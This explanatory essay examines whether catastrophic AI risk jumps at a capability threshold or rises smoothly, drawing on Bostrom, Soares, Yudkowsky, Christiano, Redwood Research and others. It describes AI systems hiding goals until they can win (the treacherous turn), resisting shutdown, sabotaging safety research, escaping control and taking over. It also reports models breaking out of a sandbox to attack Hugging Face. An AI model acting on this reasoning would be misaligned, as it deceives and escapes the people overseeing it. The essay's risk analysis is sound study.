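# Does catastrophic AI risk have a sharp threshold, or does it rise continuously with capability?

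## What would count as a threshold, and which curve it would lie on

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a great pandemic or a world war, or worse. Researchers disagree about how large that chance is and how it changes as AI systems become more capable. Some expect little danger below a critical level of capability and a great deal above it. Others expect every gain in capability to add a bit of danger, with no threshold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller disruptions could weaken society until it can no longer recover, a possibility that fits neither view well.

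The question concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Capability means what a system can do, measured by success on defined tasks or by an index that combines many tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) roughly defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk as one that allows no recovery. Here, "catastrophe" used alone covers both.

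Sensible policy depends on whether the risk has a sharp threshold. If danger stayed near zero up to a known level of capability, developers could build freely to just below that level, and governments would have one limit to enforce. A limit that everyone can see would also give rivals something definite to agree on. If danger rises with every gain in capability, somebody has to decide how much extra risk each gain is worth, and there is no natural place to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A sharp threshold makes waiting more dangerous, because a lack of incidents below it is little evidence of safety above it. A guest whom Tom Reed interviewed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 expects a crucial "phase shift" as models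 move beyond human intelligence.

### Four curves

People who argue about thresholds often have different graphs in mind. At least four turn up in the literature, and they need separate names.

The progress curve plots capability against time. Arguments about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, are mostly about this curve. The task curve plots success on a single task, such as multiplying three-digit numbers, against general capability or model size. Researchers call an ability emergent when small models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. The risk curve plots the actual probability of catastrophe, or the actual expected harm, against capability, and nobody has measured it. The expected risk curve is the estimate of someone who believes in a threshold but does not know where it lies. That person has to average over all the places where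 the threshold might be, so two people with different evidence will draw different expected risk curves for the same world.

A jump in one curve need not appear in another. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, starts to beat plain prompting only once models pass a certain size. This apparent threshold is just the point where one rising line overtakes another, and performance with chain-of-thought, added up over many tasks, improves smoothly with size. Perrier (2025) notes in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* that test loss, a measure of a model's error on data it did not train on, follows a smooth power law as models grow, while people often speculate about sudden jumps in capability and risk. Smooth loss and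 sudden jumps could both occur, since test loss does not measure danger.

The cleanest account of how the curves fit together comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work with a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In their simplest model they write it as

δ(t) = δ(A(t)),

where A(t) is the level of technology at time t and δ turns a level of technology into a level of danger. Put capability in the place of technology and the formula says that risk over time is the risk curve applied to the progress curve. How fast danger rises from one month to the next is then the slope of the risk curve multiplied by the speed of progress.

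Danger can rise suddenly over time in several ways. Capability may leap, say because one new model jumps twenty points on the index, even though danger rises only slightly with each point. Or capability may rise steadily and cross a step in the risk curve. This second case fits the image of a skater on thin ice in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026). The skater moves steadily away from the shore and the ice thins gradually, but it still breaks all at once. Fast growth in capability can also feel like a jump in danger when the risk curve is a straight line. If danger rises by one percentage point per unit of capability and capability grows by ten units a year, the climb from 0 to 100% takes a decade. On the same line, growth of a hundred units a year shortens the climb to one year, which people living through it would hardly call gradual.

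Confusing these curves leads to bad inferences. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records the argument that AI progress is narrow and gradual and that existential catastrophe is therefore neither imminent nor credible. This argument draws a conclusion about danger from a premise about the progress curve, so it needs a further claim, for instance that danger also rises gradually with capability, or that any step in it is still far off. That claim may be true, but gradual progress does not establish it. Likewise, a step in the risk curve would not by itself be a reason to expect sudden progress.

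### A step, a slope, a tipping point and a line on paper

The word "threshold" also has several meanings. The risk curve has a sharp threshold, or step, if danger jumps by a definite amount at a single capability level. A steep slope passes through the values in between. Suppose danger climbs steadily from 1% to 40% between 148 and 152 on a capability index. A system at 150 then carries an intermediate danger, and a developer with fine enough measurements could in principle detect this and stop. In practice, a steep slope and a step would be hard to tell apart because models arrive as separate releases. If each release adds ten points to the index, the four-point climb and a true step can leave identical records.

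At a tipping point, a system's own feedback takes over and carries it to a different state, and it does not come back when the original push stops. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) studies climate policy under the threat of such "abrupt, irreversible shifts in system dynamics". For AI, the usual candidate for the feedback is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable. If a developer could withdraw a dangerous model and danger fell back to its old level, the risk curve would have a step but no tipping point. A tipping point can also unfold slowly. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which melts so long after the emissions that nobody can say whether the critical level lies ahead or was passed in the 1970s.

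People also set thresholds by agreement. The signatories of the 2009 Copenhagen Accord adopted a limit of 2°C of warming and appealed to "the scientific view", but Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) point out in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that no scientific view places the threshold for dangerous change at 2°C. AI developers set thresholds of this kind too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as predefined capabilities at which extra safety measures become necessary, and recommends them on the practical ground that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Developers can instead limit risk itself. The paper's summary gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage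 points. Either kind of threshold can be set where risk rises smoothly, as a speed limit is, so its existence isn't evidence that danger jumps at that point.

### State risk and step risk

Besides how capable AI is, danger may depend on how long the world stays at a given level of capability, or on the move to a new one. The distinction between state risks and step risks seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates with time. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from a change of condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

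*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice about AI to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates over time, while surgery carries a much larger one-time risk. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his book *Superintelligence* that the state risk of the world before advanced AI, which accumulates over time, was low compared with the one-time step risk from AI.

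The term "step risk" is misleading here, because a step risk does not require a step in the risk curve. Bostrom allows that there may be no single moment of launch but a series of incremental advances and deployments, each of which could carry a small part of the transition's risk. Conversely, a state risk can have a sharp threshold if the danger per year jumps once capability passes some level.

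How speed affects the total risk depends on whether it is a state risk or a transition risk. Suppose a stretch of capability carries a state risk of 1% a year. Crossing it in ten years means a cumulative risk of about 10%, and crossing it in five means about 5%, so going faster helps if safer levels lie beyond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove a general version of this, although they assume that every technology that affects risk speeds up together, including protective ones. They find no such rule for transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed danger, however many others arrive at the same time, the pace makes no difference and only stopping reduces the total risk. If introducing several at once is more dangerous than introducing them in turn, going faster raises the total risk. These results leave out any policy response, which can change them.

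### A sharp threshold that looks smooth

Suppose a sharp threshold certainly exists. Below it, AI causes no catastrophe, and crossing it causes one at once. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 on a capability index, and every point in that range is equally likely. How would the risk appear to someone who knows only this?

The probability of catastrophe by the time capability reaches x is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x, which is (x − 100)/100. Expected risk therefore rises in a straight line, by one percentage point for each unit of capability, even though the threshold itself is sharp.

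The hazard of the next unit, given survival so far, instead rises at an increasing rate. If capability reaches 150 without a catastrophe, the threshold must lie in the remaining 50 units, each equally likely, so the next one carries a risk of 1 in 50, or 2%. In general, the hazard is the density of the threshold's distribution divided by the probability that the threshold has not yet been reached. Here, at capability x, the hazard is 1/(200 − x).

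| Capability reached | Expected risk of getting this far | Risk of the next unit, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1% |
| 125 | 25% | 1.3% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 180 | 80% | 5% |
| 190 | 90% | 10% |

The line is straight only because every point in the range is assumed equally likely to be the threshold. Someone who thinks 150 is more likely than 110 or 190 will draw an S-shaped curve. Someone who has narrowed the range to between 145 and 155 will draw a line that climbs ten percentage points per unit, and someone who knows the exact point will draw the cliff. The steepness of the expected risk curve therefore depends on how precisely a person can locate the threshold, and it can't be used to tell how sharp the threshold is.

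Liski and Salanié show that when a planner is deciding on the next small increase in capability, an unknown threshold with a continuous distribution gives that increase a "smooth expected marginal cost", equal to the hazard times the damage. They also warn against treating an unknown threshold as equivalent to a continuous rise in risk. In models with a standing hazard rate, danger continues even if capability stays where it is. In models with an unknown threshold and no delay, any level the world has reached and survived is safe permanently, so stopping at 150 brings the risk to zero and retreating to 140 gains nothing. Two analysts could therefore both report a risk of 2% and disagree about whether it is safe to stay at the current level.

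If the damage can come some time after the threshold is crossed, stopping no longer guarantees safety. In Liski and Salanié's model, a catastrophe can begin unnoticed and strike later. They define the legacy of the past as the probability that one is already under way, given survival so far. Suppose again that capability is at 150, and that a catastrophe already under way would have shown itself by now half the time. There is then a 50% chance that the threshold lies higher up, and a 25% chance that the world has crossed it but the damage is still to come. The legacy is therefore 25 out of 75, or one in three. If capability stayed at 150, each further year without damage would make it likelier that the world was safe.

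### Two games between rivals

Whether rivals can all hold back depends on what each gains by doing so. Two simple models from game theory recur throughout the debate. In one, the prisoners' dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) describes the familiar version in which cutting emissions goes against each party's self-interest no matter how the others act. Promises alone do not help, since each party has reason to break its own.

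In a coordination game, each party wants to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs. Mutual restraint can then last without outside enforcement, but so can mutual recklessness, and which one prevails depends on what the parties expect of each other.

A sharp threshold in a known place can turn the dilemma into a coordination game, because if everyone else has stopped just short of it, a party that defects brings the catastrophe on itself too. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units of capability, one more unit adds only a percentage point or two to that party's risk, and the temptation to defect may return. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used this range in a laboratory game about avoiding a shared loss. Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups that knew the threshold mostly avoided the loss, while groups that faced the full range did not.

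## The view that danger jumps once AI passes a critical point

The best-known argument for a sharp threshold is about how an AI system behaves, and it works even if the system's abilities grow smoothly. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, presents it as a story. AI systems gradually take over driving cars and trucks and steering military drones. Investigators trace accidents to the AI's poor judgement, and smarter systems have fewer of them. People conclude, with statistics to support them, that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sealed-off environment, where its behaviour inspires more confidence as its intelligence increases. Disaster follows when the researchers let it out.

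A weak AI system whose goals conflict with its makers' has reason to cooperate, because they could switch it off or rebuild it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, that reason is gone. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperating to acting against them the treacherous turn. Accident records and test results improve right up to the turn, so anyone who extrapolates from them will wrongly predict that the system will stay safe.

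The system need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time its best method is to be helpful and earn money, and it gets better at both. Then, with its goal unchanged, it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it can't yet overcome resistance, it may hide the idea until it can.

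The treacherous turn can make the risk of catastrophe jump even if no ability does. Suppose cooperating would achieve 60% as much of an AI system's goals as seizing control, and a failed attempt would achieve nothing. The system does better to cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 60%. If that chance rises smoothly with capability, the probability of catastrophe stays at zero until the chance passes 60%. The system then tries to seize control, and the probability jumps to about 60%.

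How sharply the danger jumps depends on how well the system judges its chances of success. A system that overestimates them might strike when its real chance is 20%, and would then most likely fail and give people a warning. The argument also assumes that the system has a stable goal that people would not want it to pursue to the limit, because without one it would have no reason to turn against them.

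### How strong is strong enough

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to a participant in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on his book. An AI system with this advantage can defeat any attempt to stop it. The advantage depends on how strong everyone else is, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability. The same system might have it if no comparable AI exists but lack it if there are many rivals.

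Members of the reading group argued over whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. One cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could recruit human factions too, so a takeover might look like a world war in which it advised one of the sides.

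In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a team with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most people. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. The idea that a single project could overpower everyone else therefore depends heavily on a jump in capability, or at least on growth much faster than its rivals'.

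AI systems might collectively overpower humanity even if no model ever leaps ahead of the last. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* separates the case where one AI system could take over alone from cases where several could do so, either by coordinating or by each seeking power at around the same time. He thinks people may be able to prevent the first by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. The others are harder to prevent, because the defence against a superintelligent hacker may itself be a superintelligent AI. As AI systems take on more of the economy's and the military's work, their combined power could come to exceed everything that would oppose them. Carlsmith adds that cutting off their communication might stop them from coordinating, though he doubts that this would work on highly superintelligent systems. If they seek power separately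 over a long period, people also have more time to notice and correct each attempt.

### Abilities that travel further than good behaviour

Nate Soares expects a different kind of break, which he calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work well far outside the conditions of its training, but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intend, will not.

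Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. These lessons fit together because they reflect a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to money. A system that learns enough of them falls into what he calls an attractor well, where it becomes competent at tasks that nobody trained it on. But he argues that this competence doesn't determine the system's goals, and that no similar well pulls those goals towards what people want.

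Soares gives the example of a fictional developer that trains a system to avoid wishful thinking and to let certain people shut it down. The shutdown training gives good results in every test. After the left turn, the system still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, but it no longer lets those people shut it down, because staying switched on is just as widely useful.

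Soares relies on human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection gave apes hunger and sexual desire because these drives helped spread their genes. When their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their aim, but kept the desires and invented condoms. Once humans had machines, they also broke sharply with earlier trends in speed, altitude and cargo carried. Soares uses this break to argue against people who expect a larger organisation with a slightly weaker AI to keep the first dangerous AI in check.

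Soares's critics reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent designer, or that humans owe their lead to culture, which AI systems would find already in place. Soares reports these replies but declines to argue further. He also concedes that people who doubt the left turn will probably doubt it until it is too late, because most of the advance warning he expects is evidence they have already seen. He does not consider a model's skill at answering moral questions to be much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Both points make the claim hard to test, although he says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the dispute to different assumptions about how much supervision AI systems will have,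 and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

One half of Soares's claim, that alignment fails to keep up with abilities, could be true at any speed of progress. But if abilities spread to new fields gradually, the mismatch should appear first in systems too weak to do much damage, where developers could study it. They would lose that chance only if abilities jumped or a system hid the mismatch.

### The hominid precedent and the last missing piece

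Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a broader argument about capability in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use nuclear fission as their model. Adding uranium to a mass smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and runs away if it is above one.

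The threshold is sharp because small differences in the multiplier compound. A thousand neutrons that multiply by 0.99 in each generation leave about 900 after ten generations, while a multiplier of 1.01 gives about 1,100. After a thousand generations, the first reaction has died out and the second has produced about 21 million neutrons. The outcomes differ sharply, but the two reactions look similar at first. Whether a threshold like this is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether anyone can interrupt the process in time.

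Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence has already crossed at least one threshold. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. It evolved in small steps, yet only humans have gone to the moon. They suggest that several faculties may each have had to become good enough before the whole worked. If so, AI could be one missing piece away from a similar change, and their candidates for that piece are long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. Another route is recursive self-improvement, since feedback loops often produce thresholds. They say nobody knows how far off these thresholds are.

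They concede that even if language and science transformed human life, neither need mark a threshold for AI systems, which had some of both from the outset. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, cautions against generic analogies with biology, because gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, differs so much from natural selection. Whatever evolution produced had to be encoded in a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. The piece uses this difference mainly to argue that AI won't acquire human friendliness, but the difference also weakens the inference from hominids to an AI threshold.

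Growth in model size alone also fits the hominid precedent poorly. The supplement puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, four years later. That is about five successive fourfold enlargements, none of which opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by saying the change might require an entirely different architecture and a decade of science, which makes their claim more plausible but much less specific. The hominid case is best treated as a single example of gradual change in a brain having abrupt results, and it can't be used to estimate how likely the same is for AI.

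They say their case for doom does not depend on a threshold. It requires only that AI systems keep improving, quickly or slowly, until they surpass people. Thresholds matter to them because of timing. Their example is that hominids took millions of years to get "halfway to the moon" and two days to go the rest of the way.

### Only one try

If progress is smooth, the argument for a jump in danger rests on the claim that humanity can't repeat the attempt that matters. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares superintelligent AI to a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days before engineers lost contact, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that leaked fuel vapours had built up during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced those conditions. An earlier probe, Viking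 1, could receive software updates by radio until an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna.

None of these cases happened instantly, and Yudkowsky says his argument doesn't require them to. German battalions entered France one after another in 1940, and France still had no time to rebuild its defences. He mainly argues that people must learn how to survive AI that can kill everyone by experimenting on AI that can't. A system that reasons correctly will know whether it has that ability, so its behaviour without it is a poor test of its behaviour with it, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

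Carlsmith accepts that there may be a "first critical try", which he ties to the first moment when AI systems could take over if they chose to. He doubts that this alone is alarming, because sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try. The water might be poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. He adds that people landed on the moon at the first attempt by practising in similar enough conditions, and that people could also learn from catching AI systems in failed takeover attempts. Yudkowsky replies that such practice improves the odds without adding a second try, and that the gap between test and reality is far wider for superintelligence than it was for a probe built on well-understood physics.

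A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes this as a quantitative disagreement about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will transfer to stronger ones. That seems right, but neither essay offers a measurement. Smooth progress matters here because it brings the last safe experiment closer to the first dangerous system, though the two still differ.

A point of no return doesn't always produce a sudden jump in risk either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the control problem can arise without an abrupt jump in capability, since smooth growth can also outpace the means of control. Suppose the chance that AI could defeat all resistance rises smoothly from 1% to 99% over ten years, while the chance that some system tries stays constant. Defeat would be irreversible whenever it happened, but the risk would have risen gradually. The same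 smooth rise would produce a sudden jump in risk only if the systems also held back until they expected to win, as they do in the treacherous turn.

### A stable state that disappears

Perrier models the critical point with catastrophe theory, which studies how gradual changes in conditions can abruptly change the state of a system. A single number x describes the AI system, and might represent how misaligned it is. A control parameter α describes the pressure on the system. Perrier doesn't settle what α measures, but suggests several possibilities, including computing resources, the system's agency and the strength of attacks on its safeguards. The system settles at a low point of a function V(x; α), as a ball settles in a valley.

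While α is below a critical value α_c, there is a dip near x = 0, and the ball sits safely in it. At α_c the dip disappears and the ball rolls to a distant state x̃. The loss Y is then

Y = 0 if α < α_c, and Y = g(x̃(α)) if α ≥ α_c,

where g converts distance from safety into damage.

Perrier's worked example is V = x³ − αx, where the critical value of α is zero. As printed, the formula works in reverse, because its low point, at x = √(α/3), exists only when α is above zero. Raising α past zero therefore creates the stable state instead of removing it. Changing the sign to get V = x³ + αx produces the behaviour he describes. If we picture the system as a ball resting in the dip, the ball must climb 4 units to escape at α = −3, but only 0.004 at α = −0.03. The barrier shrinks smoothly to zero as α reaches zero, and the ball then leaves at once.

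The jump in the loss is an assumption of the model. In one version, Perrier lets x̃ grow as the square root of α − α_c. With the simple damage functions he suggests, the loss then rises continuously from zero at the threshold. His main theorem instead assumes that x̃ is infinitely large at the threshold. Under that assumption, the chance of an extreme loss is close to the chance that a randomly varying α crosses α_c, so keeping α well below α_c would limit the risk. To use this result, a developer would have to know what α is and where α_c lies.

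Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to data. It describes one way a sharp threshold could arise, but it is not evidence that AI has one. Sienicki and Sienicki get a steep but continuous rise in danger from an S-shaped formula in which several factors reinforce one another. They have not calibrated their model either.

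## The view that danger rises steadily with capability

Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI system, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. He also argued that the slightly worse system would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. If both premises hold, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay at length.

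Christiano thinks history mostly supports him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that even the Industrial Revolution doesn't stand out in a graph of British GDP, which follows a smooth exponential curve.

These premises are about impact in general. The argument about danger also needs the premise that weaker systems do harm first. Suppose an AI system could one day black out a whole country. If danger rises steadily, somebody will already have built a system that could black out a city, and people will have misused it or lost control of it. Society will have survived that smaller harm, engineers will have studied the failure, and voters will have had a reason to demand precautions.

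A steady rise can still be fast. Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" by how quickly the world economy doubles. In such a takeoff, AI transforms the world earlier because weaker systems already matter. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, Christiano warned on a podcast in November 2026 that AI able to do all remote work, or even to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year.

Yudkowsky accepts that every dangerous system will have a precursor, but he doesn't expect the precursor's effects to be in proportion to its capability. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, added little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower. A precursor that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators may also wait to act, as in the treacherous turn. Yudkowsky also doubts that people would respond well to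 warnings. He notes that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly got their own vaccines.

The two also disagree about what the leap from chimpanzees to humans implies for AI. Christiano says evolution never selected for the ability to do science, so that ability could rise suddenly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects AI to improve more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that AI developers could still produce a similar leap by accident.

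Christiano's reply is a better argument for steady growth in usefulness than for steady growth in danger. Developers don't try to make AI good at escaping their control, and he says himself that features nobody is optimising often change quickly. Danger should therefore grow steadily only if it comes from skills developers want. This seems likely for hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming, but less likely for deceiving operators.

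### Several causes that grow together

Danger can rise steeply without a threshold if it has several causes. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives three reasons why the danger from AI systems that deceive their developers and work against them grows as AIs become more capable.

More capable systems are more likely to turn against their developers unnoticed, because they can do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read. Companies also give more capable systems more to do. Today, people limit what AI systems can access and check their work where mistakes would be serious, but companies will probably run powerful systems autonomously and at massive scale because doing so is very productive. More capable systems are also better at doing harm. They might sabotage safety research during their assigned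 work or escape the developer's control. After an escape, a system would still have to outcompete humanity to take over, which would be hard even if the company had been completely reckless.

Redwood Research expects the combined risk to rise rapidly around the point where AI can replace much of human cognitive work. This could happen without a sudden jump at any point. Suppose a catastrophe requires a system to turn against its developers, get an opportunity and succeed. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.1%. At 30% each it is 2.7%, and at 60% each it is about 22%. A sixfold increase in the chance of each step therefore raises the overall risk more than two-hundredfold.

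Redwood Research's guesses rise in a similar way. If a company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, Redwood guesses that AI systems that triple the pace of AI research would pose risks about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. This rises to 5% for systems that speed up research tenfold, and 25% for systems just capable enough to do all of it. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and a curve with a sudden jump could also fit all three. The case for a smooth curve depends on the causes of risk growing gradually, and a treacherous turn could still make one of them jump.

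The essay also predicts a period of warning. Severe misalignment should become plausible, with a chance above 5%, well before the total risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover, because the systems will still lack the abilities and access they need to take over. Redwood Research is less confident of this if developers can still read their models' reasoning. In that case, misalignment might become plausible only once capabilities are very high, though the overall risk would be lower.

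### Danger that depends on deployment

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think that even rapid gains in capability would have gradual effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and predict that it will transform society over decades, because companies have to turn AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

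In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change the environment. A system might be able to design a medical experiment, but it can't run one on people unless people let it. The same capability could therefore carry a low or a high risk, depending on how much power people hand over. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point beyond which humanity can't stay in control.

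Redwood Research also thinks danger depends on what people let AI systems do, but it expects companies to give them a lot of autonomy because doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary. They cite self-driving cars as a precedent. Tests of what AI can do won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how companies will behave.

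Slow adoption also gives less protection against misuse than the comparison with electricity suggests. A hospital has to train staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on an AI system, but a criminal doesn't. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says bottlenecks delay AI's good and bad effects, but especially its useful integration into the economy.

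Some harm can come before deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI gave the models too much power by putting them in a weak sandbox. That answer would fit their distinction between capability and power, but the incident fits poorly with their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

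The pace of adoption could change too. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which takes time. Ajeya Cotra, debating him, asks whether AI could instead transfer skills from fields where data is easy to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement might bring some discontinuities in impact, and they call for early warning systems to detect it.

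### What would tell the two views apart

If danger rises steadily, small accidents should be common long before a catastrophe, and the severity of the worst accident so far should increase gradually. A $10 million loss would come before a $100 million loss, and both before a $1 billion one. Jasmine Sun expects something like this in *agi (disambiguation)*, where she compares AI to climate change and predicts that more powerful systems will magnify harms that already occur. If there is a sharp threshold, a disaster far worse than any earlier accident could follow a long record of minor ones.

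Accident counts can't settle whether danger rises steadily with capability, because they also depend on how much people use AI. If people use AI a hundred times as much and the accident rate per task falls to a tenth, there will be ten times as many accidents even though each task is safer. Accidents can also happen before Bostrom's treacherous turn without indicating that it is coming. Better evidence for the steady view would be failed attempts at the dangerous behaviour itself. Weak systems would make clumsy efforts to escape or gain forbidden access, and stronger ones would gradually get better at it. People disagree about whether the attack on Hugging Face belongs in this series.

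If danger rises steadily with capability, developers should also be able to adjust safeguards by degrees. A company could let an AI agent work unsupervised for an hour, see what goes wrong, and then try two hours. *Why They Disagree* records a similar argument from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who expects systems as smart as a cat to come first and developers to add guardrails as they go, much as engineers refined turbojets over decades. If there is a sharp threshold, this experience could mislead developers, because a safeguard might hold against every weaker system and fail completely against the first one able to defeat it.

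Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written after the Hugging Face attack, argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and that less sweeping measures will be enough. The essay draws on experience of environmental debates and disclaims expert knowledge of AI.

### A slope too steep to react to

Even if risk rises continuously, it may rise too fast for people to act on the warnings. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a rise to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, but which nobody should ski down. The essay discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. If Redwood Research's guesses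 are right and a company goes from tripling the pace of AI research to fully automating it in one year, the unmitigated risk would rise a hundredfold in that year, which is less time than many laws take to pass.

One reply is that people can affect how quickly the danger rises over time. Slower development leaves more time between one accident and the next, worse one. Approaching a sharp threshold slowly would also give people longer to prepare, but it wouldn't make the jump in danger any smaller. Redwood Research also expects that burdensome precautions will become much easier to argue for as the period of rapidly rising danger approaches, because AI will clearly be very powerful by then.

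This reply depends on people acting on what they see. A company that fears its rivals may not slow down, and Yudkowsky's Covid example shows that obvious trouble doesn't guarantee an adequate response. A steady rise in danger is safer than a sharp threshold only if people have enough time to respond between the first serious warning and a catastrophe.

### How much of the disagreement is about gradual change

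*Why They Disagree* gives a rough idea of how much depends on this point. It used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimists with pessimists. It found seven disagreements between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. One is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four others follow from it. The other two concern whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to counter rogue ones, while Yampolskiy says an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. They would still disagree about recovery even if they agreed that progress would be gradual.

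The podcast's guests as a whole gave less prominence to gradual change. Only two speakers explicitly argued that gradual development would let people build in safety controls at each stage, while ten said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. In the average dispute over existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts, but these covered many subjects. People can also believe that risk rises continuously and still be pessimistic. Three speakers argued that the damage from a failure grows with a system's capability, so that AI on the scale of a civilisation could cause a catastrophe on the same scale.

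## The view that small harms accumulate until society can no longer recover

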